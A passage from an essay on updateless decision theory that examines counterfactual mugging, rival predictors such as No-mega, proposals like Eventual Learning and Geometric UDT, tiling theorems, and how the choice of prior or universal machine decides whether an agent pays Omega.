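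Eventual Learning instead changes the decision rule. At time t, the agent evaluates policies using its beliefs from time f(t), which lags behind t but keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually updates on every fact. If f(t) were equal to t, the agent would update immediately and so be updateful. Demski intends f(t) to grow more slowly.

Suppose the agent updates more slowly, always using the beliefs it held 52 weeks ago. If Omega keeps returning about one coin, the agent pays for about a year and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every week after the first year, because its old beliefs then include the fact that Omega runs this game but not the result of the latest toss. Demski wants a learning agent to treat independent coins this way. Lizard World also loses its influence after a year, because by then the agent's old beliefs include the fact that it is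 on Earth.

The delay gives an agent a reason to adopt the middle standpoint, which takes Omega's game as given but not the coin, when it has known about Omega for a long time and has only just heard about the coin. In Nesov's problem, the agent hears about both in the same conversation, so no delay can separate them. An agent with a 52-week delay that was meeting Omega for the first time would still decide using beliefs that gave weight to No-mega.

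Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but he doesn't insist that a rational agent must satisfy it. He leaves open whether any prior is rich enough to let an ordinary UDT agent learn what situation it is in, pay in counterfactual muggings and still satisfy Learning-UDT. One response to *In defense of open minded UDT* argued that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means moving to something like a posterior, and an agent that stays tied to a counterfactual world never does that.

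### Limiting what one world may reward in another

An agent could keep UDT unchanged and still learn if its prior limited how much one world could reward the agent's behaviour in another. Suppose the lizards care only about the agent's first ten muggings. A UDT agent may then refuse ten times, but it will pay from the eleventh onwards. If the lizards care about every mugging, and the reward is always large enough, it will never pay. The prior therefore has to limit how long one world can influence decisions in another, not just how probable that world is.

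An imaginary critic in the essay asks why anyone should believe in such a limit, and says that unless reality has one too, Demski is "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes that Lizard World and endless muggings on a single coin are possible. He compares the limit to the assumption, common in the study of learning, that an environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this of the real world, but if exploring could be fatal, a rational agent might never explore, and there would be little to study. This is a good reason for a theorist to make the assumption, but it doesn't show that an agent ought to believe it.

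Demski also suspects that the limit might follow from the agent's finite resources. The lizards influence an agent only if it thinks their predictions match what it would really do, and such an agent can hold only finitely many of these beliefs at a time. A commenter went further and suggested that limits on computing power remove the problem, because an agent gains more by thinking about likelier worlds, lizards with similar resources would have little reason to think about us, and lizards with vastly greater resources would be too complicated for us to analyse. This may explain why a real agent would ignore Lizard World. But an agent that ignores the lizards because it hasn't worked out what they want is only approximating UDT with a broad prior, and its approximation omits the lizards' influence.

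### Revising the prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed changing the prior, without conditioning it on evidence, for agents that at first fail to conceive of some possibilities. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its plan and ignores any possibility it discovers later. An "open-minded" one replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

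The example is a game of Chicken, in which the driver who swerves loses face and a crash is worst for both. Alice faces a predictor that moves first. Initially she assumes that it will swerve if it expects her to keep driving whatever it does. When it keeps driving anyway, she thinks for the first time of a "crazy" predictor that never swerves. She revises her prior by asking what probability this type should have had before the game, rather than simply how likely it is given what she has just seen. With a loss of 1 for swerving and 10 for crashing, she should now swerve if the revised prior gives the crazy type a probability above 1/10.

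An open-minded agent can't remove No-mega's influence merely by becoming aware of more things, because new awareness can add a contrary predictor as easily as it can add a crazy driver. Suppose an agent has thought only of Omega, and so plans to pay. It then reads Caspian's comment and decides that it should have given Omega's game and No-mega equal probability all along. Its revised prior is the one in the 2020 table, so the agent now refuses to pay.

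Reflection on how to set priors might remove No-mega's influence. Someone who had worked on the original proposal commented on Demski's essay that the prior was meant to change either through new awareness or through "philosophy", which could lead the agent to adopt an objective prior if there is one. If an agent concluded that its prior had given Lizard World far too much weight, it could correct the mistake and pay Omega. Living on Earth wouldn't be enough to justify the correction, which depends on how probable Lizard World was before the agent knew where it lived.

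Demski's own argument for revision begins with uncertainty about which prior is correct. Suppose people have narrowed their prior down to two candidates and are about to build an AI that could find out which is theirs. They would want the AI to act on what it found rather than average the two candidates forever. He thinks people are in the same position with respect to themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

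The forum member cousin_it objected that ordinary UDT already handles this sort of uncertainty. If a long computation would reveal which of two envelopes holds $100 and which leads to a loss of $10,000, a UDT agent does the computation and opens the one with $100. Demski replied with an example he later used in *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025). An agent thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be the correct thing to value, and it will soon find out which is. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are.

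| Policy | Each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world | Each hypothesis values what happens in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to be correct | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever turns out to be incorrect | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, cousin_it is right, and the best policy is to find out what matters and act accordingly. In the right-hand column, the agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Demski calls the hypotheses in that column "nosy neighbors" because each assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false. As with No-mega, what the agent does in one world counts in another. Treating the correct prior as one more unknown therefore doesn't guarantee that evidence will settle the matter.

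*Geometric UDT* proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. The agent works out how well an updateful policy would do under each hypothesis and uses that policy as the fallback if bargaining fails. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback. With the nosy neighbours, the fallback is to make puppies or rainbows, depending on which hypothesis turns out to be correct. The agent rejects making only rainbows because that would reduce the payoff under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. No other policy does better than the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the agent keeps the fallback and acts on what it learns. Demski describes the result as replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one.

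The proposal protects Earth from lizards who want the agent to burn money, since the fallback is not to burn it and Earth would lose from any change. It does less well with the original Lizard World, where the lizards reward refusing Omega. The fallback there is also to refuse, because an updateful agent would. Paying would leave the lizard hypothesis worse off than the fallback, so the agent refuses even if its honest prior gives Lizard World a tiny probability. The result also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, paying costs $100 under tails and brings nothing in return, so the agent refuses Omega even without lizards.

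Demski had noticed the last difficulty in the 2024 essay. He avoided it there in a toy calculation by setting the fallback at $0 for each side of the coin. In this example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega visits five times about the same toss. Maximising the product of the final amounts for the two sides gives a compromise between them.

| Number of payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product (millions) |
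|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, where standard UDT would pay all five times. But this result depends largely on the choice of fallback. If the fallback were the $500 that each side keeps by refusing, the tails side would lose from any payment and would never agree to one.

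*Geometric UDT* acknowledges another weakness. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, nothing can benefit both, so the product of the gains is never positive and the agent can't tell a real improvement from the fallback. A very broad set of hypotheses would contain many such pairs. One commenter also rejected the proposal's starting point, arguing that an agent facing two nosy hypotheses should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski answered that the agent can know that, whatever its true values are, bargaining serves them better than a policy that might ignore them completely. They disagree about whether an agent should always maximise its own explicit estimate of expected utility.

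### Whether a learning agent would bind itself

The main objection to Eventual Learning is that the agent will try to prevent itself from learning. During the first year of Omega's single repeated coin, the agent with a 52-week delay values each later payment at $4,950 on average before discounting, but it foresees that it will stop paying once its old beliefs include the toss. It would therefore sign a contract that penalised every refusal, so it has the dynamic inconsistency that UDT was supposed to avoid.

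Demski's imaginary critic adds that UDT departs from what is best locally only when it has a good reason, and that learning means ignoring that reason. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. He also questions whether UDT does any better on self-binding. As of his August 2024 essay, he knew of no "tiling theorem" for UDT, a proof that an agent following the theory won't want to replace it. It was "only a conjecture" that UDT endorses itself. He expected an agent with a broad prior to modify itself out of ignorance, and thought that if he could see UDT's learning problem, so could a rational agent.

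*Understanding Trust* (March 2025) presents such theorems in what its authors call mathematical sketches. The simplest is about UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes *Policy Fairness*, which requires the agent to expect the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour, whether or not one of them involves self-modification. Any policy that includes self-modification has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent expects the same utility from both, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

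The theorem holds whatever else is in the prior. An agent that gives Lizard World a probability of one half will see no advantage in becoming one that ignores lizards, if it satisfies Policy Fairness. This answers Demski's claim that no theorem exists and supports his imaginary critic. The theorem doesn't show that the agent's prior is good, because the agent uses that same prior to decide whether to change.

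Policy Fairness is also doubtful for the agents in dispute. It requires policies with the same outward behaviour to have exactly equal expected utility. But a prior broad enough to include lizards who reward updateful behaviour presumably also includes beings who reward agents for rewriting their own code. Unless the effects of all such beings happened to cancel, one of these policies would have higher expected utility than another, and the agent might modify itself after all. So Demski could still be right about agents with broad priors, although the theorem covers agents whose priors meet its assumptions.

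*Understanding Trust* itself treats this theorem as not very satisfying, because UDT1.1 makes a single choice for all situations, so no earlier self really has to trust a later one. The paper's goal is a theorem for agents that can't predict exactly what they will do later, and it proves one for UDT1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses one action at a time. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each act of self-modification may change only one entry in the policy, and the agent must be able to judge how good its best choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which the paper compares to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

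Another assumption, *Fine-Grained Fairness*, bears on a commenter's objection to Demski's essay. The commenter thought the conjecture was probably false because a later decision may be correlated with different facts from an earlier one. For example, a person who programs an AI to take some action may be deciding much as other people would, whereas the AI, choosing for itself 1,000 years later, may decide much as other AIs would. The earlier agent might then prefer to fix the action in advance. Demski replied that a theorem would have to assume that forcing a later action has the same correlations as taking it, which the commenter called a big assumption. Fine-Grained Fairness has much the same effect. It says that the agent expects the same utility from forcing a later action as from an outwardly identical act that doesn't force it, given that it will take the later action anyway. The theorem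 therefore excludes the commenter's case by assumption rather than refuting it.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special class of actions that always work, while the second allows any action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Unsigned notes titled *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claim to weaken the chess-like assumption for UDT1.0. According to the notes, if the agent misjudges its best choice by at most ε, it can prefer self-modification by at most ε, and under further conditions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. These claims need independent checking. Even if they hold, they concern how well the agent evaluates its options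 and don't settle how much weight it should give to worlds it has ruled out.

None of these theorems shows that an agent following Eventual Learning would be content to keep updating, so the objection to Eventual Learning stands. The case of an open-minded agent is less clear. Macé and his co-authors think such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computation, it could lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to open-minded agents. They leave open when these conditions hold.

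Demski and colleagues themselves doubt that an agent should always trust its starting beliefs. An agent with limited computing power begins with beliefs that it hasn't had time to make coherent, and they say that a policy based on those beliefs would be "basically arbitrary". They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but don't yet know how to achieve this. The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn".

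## Whether a reasonable prior settles the answer

The LessWrong member who argued with Nesov about Upsilon in 2010 also complained more broadly that any intention to pay or refuse was a "bead jar guess", because nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber No-megas. The term is forum slang for a guess based on no information, like guessing how many beads in an unseen jar are red. By this argument, anyone who wanted to follow UDT would have to know their own prior more accurately than a human could.

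A UDT agent pays if 4,950w + B is positive, where w is the prior probability of Omega's game and B is the outside incentive. The complaint is that nobody knows the sign of this sum. Counting predictors wouldn't be enough to find it, because B also depends on how much each of them pays. But the agent could pay without knowing how common No-megas are if some general principle ensured that B was zero, or too small to outweigh 4,950w. People have looked for such a principle in symmetry and simplicity. Wei Dai suggested a different view of what a prior is, on which a disagreement about the sign might be no worse than a disagreement about values.

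### Pairing each predictor with its opposite

Another participant in the 2010 discussion answered the complaint with an argument from symmetry. For any predictor who treats agents that would pay Omega differently from agents that would refuse, we can describe an opposite predictor who swaps the treatments. No-mega's opposite, whom the participants called Yes-mega, gives $10,000 to agents that would pay. The argument assumes that a predictor and its opposite are equally probable, so that every pair cancels, as No-mega and MetaOmega did. B is then zero and the agent pays.

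Omega also treats payers and refusers differently, so the argument needs a reason why Omega's opposite doesn't cancel Omega. The opposite swaps the two treatments and keeps everything else the same. It gives everyone the same explanation of the rules that Omega gives, but on heads rewards only those who would have refused, so it is a deceiver who claims to be Omega. Omega is trustworthy by assumption, so the participant considered the deceiver much less probable than Omega and left it out.

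Paying can be better even if Omega is only slightly more probable than the deceiver. Suppose the deceiver also asks for $100 on tails and keeps it. On average, a payer then loses $50 and a refuser gains $5,000, so paying is worse by $5,050. If Omega and the deceiver were equally probable, the agent should refuse, because their rewards would cancel and only the cost of paying would remain. Paying is better as long as the deceiver is less than about 98% as probable as Omega.

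However, stipulating that Omega is trustworthy doesn't create this difference, because it leaves the prior probability of meeting a deceiver unchanged. The argument works only if honest predictors were more probable than deceivers from the start. This is plausible, because one rule can describe both what an honest predictor announces and what it does, while describing a deceiver takes a separate rule for each.

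The critic pointed out that if honest predictors are more probable than deceivers, a pair with one of each doesn't cancel. The defender replied that the problem doesn't specify that No-mega and similar beings are honest. For a version in which every predictor is honest, the defender offered a second definition of an opposite, which reverses a predictor's announcements as well as its behaviour. Omega's opposite would then truthfully announce that it rewards people who refuse *it*. The critic objected that predictors were paired because the opposite's behaviour depended on how the agent responds to Omega, and under this definition it doesn't.

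The defender admitted to being uneasy because they couldn't prove that tiny probabilities wouldn't dominate the calculation if the symmetry failed, especially with high stakes, and they were right to worry. Suppose Omega's game has a prior probability of one in a million, so that 4,950w is just under half a cent. Suppose also that predictors who give refusers $10,000 have a combined probability of one in 2,000, and that predictors who give payers $10,000 have the same combined probability. Each group contributes $5 to B, with opposite signs. If the predictors who reward refusers are 0.1% more probable than that, B falls to minus half a cent, which outweighs 4,950w, so the agent refuses. With rewards of $10 million, an imbalance of one part in a million is enough.

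Nesov also wrote, in a comment on the 2020 post, that if we allow predictors that the problem doesn't specify, their incentives are "all over the place" and so almost certainly cancel out. They do cancel if the agent's prior gives each predictor an even chance of favouring payers or refusers. But a prior may instead give these possibilities definite, unequal weights that nobody has worked out. B then has a definite value, which need not be near zero.

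Suppose ten predictors are each as probable as Omega's game, and a separate coin toss decides whether each one gives $10,000 to payers or to refusers. The two sides balance exactly only about 25% of the time. Otherwise one side has at least two more predictors, so B is at least 20,000w in one direction, which outweighs Omega's 4,950w. With a million such predictors, the chance of an exact balance is below 0.1%.

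Even so, an agent that can't work out B may have a reason to pay. Suppose it considers any positive value of B exactly as likely as the matching negative value. Its best estimate of B is then zero and that of 4,950w + B is 4,950w, so it should pay, even though the chance that the sum is positive may be little more than even. This applies Meacham's proposal for agents that are unsure what their initial credences were. Not knowing whether Omegas outnumber No-megas therefore favours paying, provided that the uncertainty is symmetric in this way. With w at one in a million, though, a slight suspicion that refusers do better elsewhere would make the agent refuse if it lowered the estimate of B by half a cent.

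Demski met the same argument in the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT*. He had claimed that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably not learn, because it would obey imaginary lizards. A commenter replied that lizard worlds have a systematic effect only if those that reward a given behaviour outnumber the "anti-lizard" worlds that penalise it. Demski agreed that he had been "overstating", but still doubted that everything cancels. He now claimed only that, unless somebody designs the prior to avoid the problem, a UDT agent will probably face many situations where other possibilities influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

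Neither of them offered a way to estimate how often this happens. The exception for a specially designed prior doesn't help much, because anyone who chose a prior under which all such worlds cancel would be choosing it to get a particular answer, just as a critic does by adding No-mega.

### The many-gods objection

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet, because believers give up little and might gain an infinite reward. A standard reply, the *many-gods objection*, is that some other god might reward disbelief, so the bet gives no more reason to believe than to disbelieve. Participants in the 2010 and 2020 discussions compared No-mega to one of these rival gods. One participant concluded that nobody should plan their life around imagined godlike beings, since there should be as many who reward any act as who punish it.

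The comparison can support either side, depending on whether Omega counts as one of the gods. If it does, Omega's reward cancels along with No-mega's, and the agent should keep its $100, as the 2020 post concluded. If it doesn't, Omega's reward remains after the others cancel, and the agent should pay. Nesov recognised this difficulty. He thought the real problem was how to keep Omega in the calculation instead of discarding it as just another arbitrary predictor, not that No-megas might enter the calculation.

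In Pascal's case, someone who had seen a miracle would have a reason to take the god who performed it more seriously than the rest. Meeting Omega doesn't give a UDT agent a similar reason to favour one predictor over the other, because the meeting doesn't change how probable the two predictors were beforehand.

Pascal's infinite reward also makes it hard to weigh one god against another. If two gods both offer infinite rewards, both expected values are infinite, even if one god is a million times more probable. With finite rewards, a difference in probability can determine which expected value is higher, so showing that Omega is more probable than No-mega would help the case for paying.

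### The cost of mentioning Omega

In the 2016 thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that an agent with a broad prior, such as the universal prior, would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. His comment didn't explain why muggers would be more likely. Someone playing devil's advocate replied that other probabilities matter too, and that nobody knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior.

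A commenter under the 2020 post argued that No-mega is less probable than Omega under a universal prior, which roughly halves a world's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. Suppose that describing Omega takes 1,000 bits, and so does describing a being that rewards behaviour in some other world. Such a being could care about any world, so a description of No-mega must also specify the world with Omega, which brings the total to 2,000 bits. Even if the reference to Omega is part of what makes something a No-mega, the commenter expected No-mega to need several hundred more bits than Omega.

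The original poster objected that No-mega might predict the agent's response without simulating its meeting with Omega. The commenter answered that the argument doesn't depend on how No-mega predicts the response. This seems right, because a full description has to specify which response No-mega rewards, whatever method it uses.

Let c be the number of extra bits needed to describe No-mega. Its prior probability is then w/2ᶜ. If it gives M dollars to refusers and nothing else contributes to B, the agent refuses when

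M × w/2ᶜ > 4,950w, which is the same as M > 4,950 × 2ᶜ

The probability of Omega's game drops out of the comparison, so the comparison works however improbable Omega is. Unlike the symmetry argument, it doesn't become more fragile as w shrinks.

| Extra bits to describe No-mega (c) | No-mega's probability compared with Omega's game | Reward above which the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | $4,950 |
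| 1 | Half | $9,900 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | About $5.1 million |
| 20 | About one millionth | About $5.2 billion |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | About $6 × 10³³ |

Caspian's No-mega pays $10,000, so a penalty of two bits is enough to make the agent pay Omega. If the penalty were several hundred bits, as the commenter expected, nobody could offer enough money to make the agent refuse.

But the penalty may be much smaller. A program for Omega's game must already contain the request for $100 and some way of predicting the agent's answer, because Omega uses both when the coin lands heads. A program for No-mega can use the same parts, reward a "no" instead of a "yes", and leave out the coin. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines, and a few edits would turn it into one for No-mega. The new program could be a few bits longer, and it isn't obvious that it would be longer at all. With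 a reward of $10,000, the answer depends on whether c is above or below about 1.01.

A simplicity penalty also does not grow as fast as the reward can. The number 10⁴⁰ is far larger than 5,068,800, the exact threshold for ten extra bits, but it has a shorter description. Suppose No-mega needs 100 extra bits and a reward of 10⁴⁰ dollars adds another 20. Its probability is then w/2¹²⁰, and it contributes about −7,500w to B. If utility equals dollars for every sum, the agent refuses to pay despite the penalty.

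Bounded utility prevents this. If the best possible outcome is worth at most $1 billion more to the agent than the worst, an 18-bit penalty is enough to stop any single No-mega from reversing the answer. For agents with unbounded utility, some forum members have discussed a "leverage penalty", which would lower the probability of a hypothesis as its stakes rise. This would be an additional assumption, since a preference for short descriptions doesn't imply it.

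The argument also covers only predictors whose descriptions mention Omega. Beings like Demski's lizards reward updateful behaviour in general, which means conditioning on what you have observed and then taking the action that looks best. That rule doesn't mention Omega, and describing it might take fewer bits than describing Omega's game, with its coin, prediction and two payments, so the lizards could be more probable than Omega. Beings that reward *updateless* behaviour in general might have equally short descriptions, or shorter ones, since their rule leaves out the conditioning. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either kind of being, so a defender of paying would have to rely on symmetry again.

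### Which language to measure in

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. For a universal prior, we choose the language by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter describe this choice as a long-standing open question in the mathematical study of description length. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, illustrates the problem with a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. In most languages, a program for the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door is much longer than one for the laws of physics alone. But the program with Bigfoot is short on some convoluted machine that has him built in.

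The usual reply is that the choice of machine doesn't matter much, because any universal machine can imitate any other when given a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes the probability of a hypothesis by at most a fixed factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi objects that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to go next door. He also wants a better answer for his friend than that they will eventually agree.

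UDT is in a worse position than Matolcsi because its answer to Omega depends on the original weights. If No-mega's description is ten bits shorter than Omega's in some language, No-mega is 1,024 times as probable and can make the agent refuse Omega by offering $5. Evidence eventually overcomes this fixed factor for an agent making ordinary predictions, but the factor can permanently determine how a UDT agent treats Omega.

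*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally under a bad universal prior, but that adding exploration can help. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can lead AIXI to actions whose results correct its beliefs. Exploration doesn't help an agent facing Omega in the same way, because the agent already knows that it isn't in No-mega's world and has nothing left to discover.

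A defender of the simplicity argument could exclude the worst cases by allowing only ordinary-looking languages and ruling out machines with Bigfoot or No-mega built in. But the number of bits needed to express "pay if the answer is no" or "toss a coin" also varies by a few between ordinary languages, and a difference of one or two bits can reverse the answer in Caspian's case. The restriction therefore settles the answer only if the penalty is large in every language it allows.

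Every prior has to favour simplicity in one sense, but it could still put No-mega ahead of Omega. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a prior can give at most a million separate hypotheses a probability of one in a million or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, nearly all the long ones must have tiny probabilities. But a prior can still rank the first trillion hypotheses in any order.

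People might favour simplicity for the better reason that simple laws have predicted their observations well. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi argues that using this success to choose a prior is a kind of cheating, because nobody comes to prefer mathematically simple worlds while "floating in the void". The preference appeals to people who have already seen physics experiments succeed, so it contains an update on evidence. A UDT agent whose prior takes account of the success of physics but not its meeting with Omega needs a reason to treat the two differently.

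*PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post about how to weigh all possible realities, considers avoiding the choice of weights by adding up everything that happens across infinitely many worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. It acknowledges that the total would probably depend on the order in which we add the worlds, and that the only principled order might come from a universal Turing machine. In Omega's case, we would still have to choose a machine before knowing whether payers or refusers come out ahead.

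### The prior as a measure of caring

Wei Dai raised the problem of choosing a universal Turing machine in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but anyone who looked at a universal prior could work out which machine it used, and Dai asked where that information came from. Evolution might have built useful expectations into our genes, but Dai argued that if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it must have had its own prior, which raises the same question.

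Dai considered four interpretations of a prior. Perhaps only one world is real, and the prior expresses beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and it expresses beliefs about which one we are in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and it measures how real each one is. Or perhaps all worlds are real, and it measures how much we care about what happens in each. Dai found something arbitrary in all four, but leaned towards the last because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

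This reading suits UDT, which multiplies each world's probability by the utility of what happens there and uses only the product. If we multiply a world's probability by some factor and divide all the utilities in that world by the same factor, every policy keeps its place in the ranking. Consider two agents facing the possibilities in the 2020 table:

| Agent | Weight on Omega's game | Weight on No-mega's world | Value of a dollar in No-mega's world | Pay | Refuse |
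|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2,475 | 5,000 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 4,455 | 9,000 |

The second agent seems much more confident in Omega, but it also values money in No-mega's world nine times as highly. All its totals are 1.8 times the first agent's, so the two agents make the same choice. We therefore can't tell from their choices of policy which part of the calculation is belief and which is value.

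On Dai's reading, an agent that pays Omega and one that refuses needn't disagree about any fact. One may care more than the other about how things go in No-mega's world. It is then no stranger for the answer to depend on the prior than for it to depend on the utility function. The reading also explains why an agent might keep giving weight to worlds it knows it isn't in, since people can care about what happens in places where they will never be.

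A reader of Dai's post worried that if people may choose how much each world counts, they could choose a prior under which everything turns out the way they want. Dai answered that a prior isn't something to pick for convenience, any more than people rewrite their utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai said, they probably already cared more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point.

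Dai's answer works for lottery tickets because people have firm habits about them. Hardly anyone has a settled attitude to the relative importance of Omega's game and No-mega's world, so asking what we care about may leave the sign of 4,950w + B as uncertain as before. Dai acknowledged that his reading adds another hard problem about values, which might never be solved. In a comment on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya 2014), he thought it just as plausible that people should distribute their care differently from the universal prior. He guessed that progress would first require a better understanding of what it means to have certain values.

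Even without No-mega, the caring view leaves the answer to Nesov's original problem unsettled. If "fair" describes the agent's beliefs about Omega's coin, the agent need not care equally about the heads world and the tails world. An agent that gives the heads world less than 1/101 of its care refuses to pay. That would be a peculiar attitude before the toss, since the agent would also accept terrible odds when betting on tails. If the agent cared about both worlds equally until it heard the result, and then cared only about tails, it would be updating its care instead of its beliefs. A defender of UDT still has to explain what is wrong with updating care this way.

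Matolcsi says he would give only about 0.1% of his care to weightings based on mathematical simplicity, and the rest to many others, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. He then adjusts for where his choices can make a difference. His surroundings seem to follow simple physical laws, and he has little idea what would help a dramatic world whose ruler is hiding from him. After several such adjustments, he estimates that only about 1% of his influence on what he cares about comes through the non-simple weightings, though he calls his numbers "kind of made up". A very strange prior can therefore lead to fairly normal behaviour. But this depends on his not knowing what strange worlds reward, whereas No-mega's description specifies exactly what it rewards.

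The tolerance that attracted Dai to the caring view is also a drawback. *PSA* objects that probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. If the prior is only a measure of caring, Matolcsi's friend could defend his expectations by saying that he cares a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot in the next room, but most people would say he has made a mistake.

### Finding out which prior is correct

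Demski thinks people can be mistaken about their priors. His *In defense of open minded UDT* includes an imaginary critic, who says that an agent must trust its own prior because that prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Under the conditions Levinstein studies, an agent that rates possible beliefs by how well they would serve its later decisions will rate its own current beliefs highest.

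Demski replies that this holds only if the agent can write out the alternative beliefs in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he knows more, even though she doesn't know what his beliefs are, and she can think the same about the beliefs she will hold next year. The critic answers that Alice will adopt Bob's probabilities when she learns them, which ordinary updating already allows. Demski responds that Bob's beliefs may be too large and detailed for Alice to anticipate every form they might take.

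Demski argues that choosing a prior for UDT requires some standard besides accuracy. He calls this standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to the view of morality that Yudkowsky defended on LessWrong. Roughly, the standard comes from what people would endorse, but they can be wrong about what that is.

This needn't contradict Dai's suggestion. People often find out what they value by thinking about it, and sometimes decide they were mistaken. If a prior measures caring, finding the correct one could be part of the same process. The two views differ more over what an agent should do in the meantime. An agent that treats its present prior as expressing its values has no reason to distrust the answer that prior gives about Omega. On Demski's view, a weight of one half on No-mega might be an error, and the agent should be ready to revise it.

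Demski's view allows for a correct answer about Omega, but he doesn't claim to know the correct prior or how to find it. Dai didn't fully commit to the caring view. In a 2024 comment on Demski's essay, he said he wasn't sure that priors are subjective.

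## Whether an adversary can exploit the dependence

An agent has to act on its prior even when it is unsure the prior is correct, and the remaining objection to UDT is that an adversary could exploit this. The adversary would have to profit at an actual agent's expense, whereas a theorist who adds No-mega to a problem gains only an argument.

Several kinds of adversary might try to exploit the dependence, with quite different chances of success: someone who tells the agent about No-mega, a real predictor who makes offers or threats, whoever builds the agent, beings in the worlds the prior covers, and rivals who commit themselves first.

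### Telling the agent about No-mega

Suppose a UDT agent plans to pay Omega, and someone tells it about No-mega to try to change its mind. Hearing the story is an observation, so the agent does not change the weights in its prior. If the prior made No-mega a thousand times less probable than Omega's game, the agent still uses that ratio and still pays.

The story could matter as evidence if No-mega based its payments on how agents respond to Omega after hearing that same story. But anyone can make up a story about No-mega, so hearing one is weak evidence.

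The storyteller also has little to gain, because an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $100. A storyteller who wants the money has to ask for it, as the mugger does in Pascal's mugging. If an updateful agent's utility equals dollars and it gives the mugger a one in a billion chance of keeping his promise, it will hand over $100 for any promise above $100 billion. The mugger has spent nothing and can return the next day with another promise.

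UDT offers no protection against this. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will promise it $1 trillion for $100, and a one in a billion chance that such a person would deliver. A policy of paying is then worth

1/1,000 × ($1 trillion/1 billion − $100) = 1/1,000 × $900 = $0.90

so a UDT agent pays too. The 1 in 1,000 affects the size of the result but not its sign. The promise and the reward belong to the same world, so this is an ordinary problem where updating makes no difference. A fixed prior stops a storyteller from giving No-mega more influence over how the agent treats Omega. It doesn't stop a mugger from making a promise that the prior already took seriously.

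Both kinds of agent could limit the damage with bounded utility. An online essay, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, shows how to exploit anyone who instead treats very small probabilities as zero. Suppose your friend ignores every probability of 1/20 or less. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, pay him a penny on any number from 1 to 19, and take everything he owns on a 20. By his rule he can't lose, so he keeps playing until a 20 comes up. The essay also considers agents whose doubts grow faster than the promised reward. A mugger who can't get $20 from such an agent all at once may succeed by asking for a penny 2,000 times, with a smaller promise each time.

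### Possibilities the agent has not thought through

A storyteller has more power over an open-minded agent that had never conceived of No-mega, because hearing about No-mega may lead the agent to revise its prior and refuse to pay. The agent would go back to paying if it also thought of an equally probable MetaOmega, who cancels No-mega out, but the storyteller can choose to mention only one of them.

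An adversary who wants the agent's money could describe a predictor who rewards agents for paying him. The agent's best defence is to consider what other predictors the adversary could have described. A predictor who rewards agents for refusing to pay is just as easy to imagine, and the adversary had an obvious reason not to mention it.

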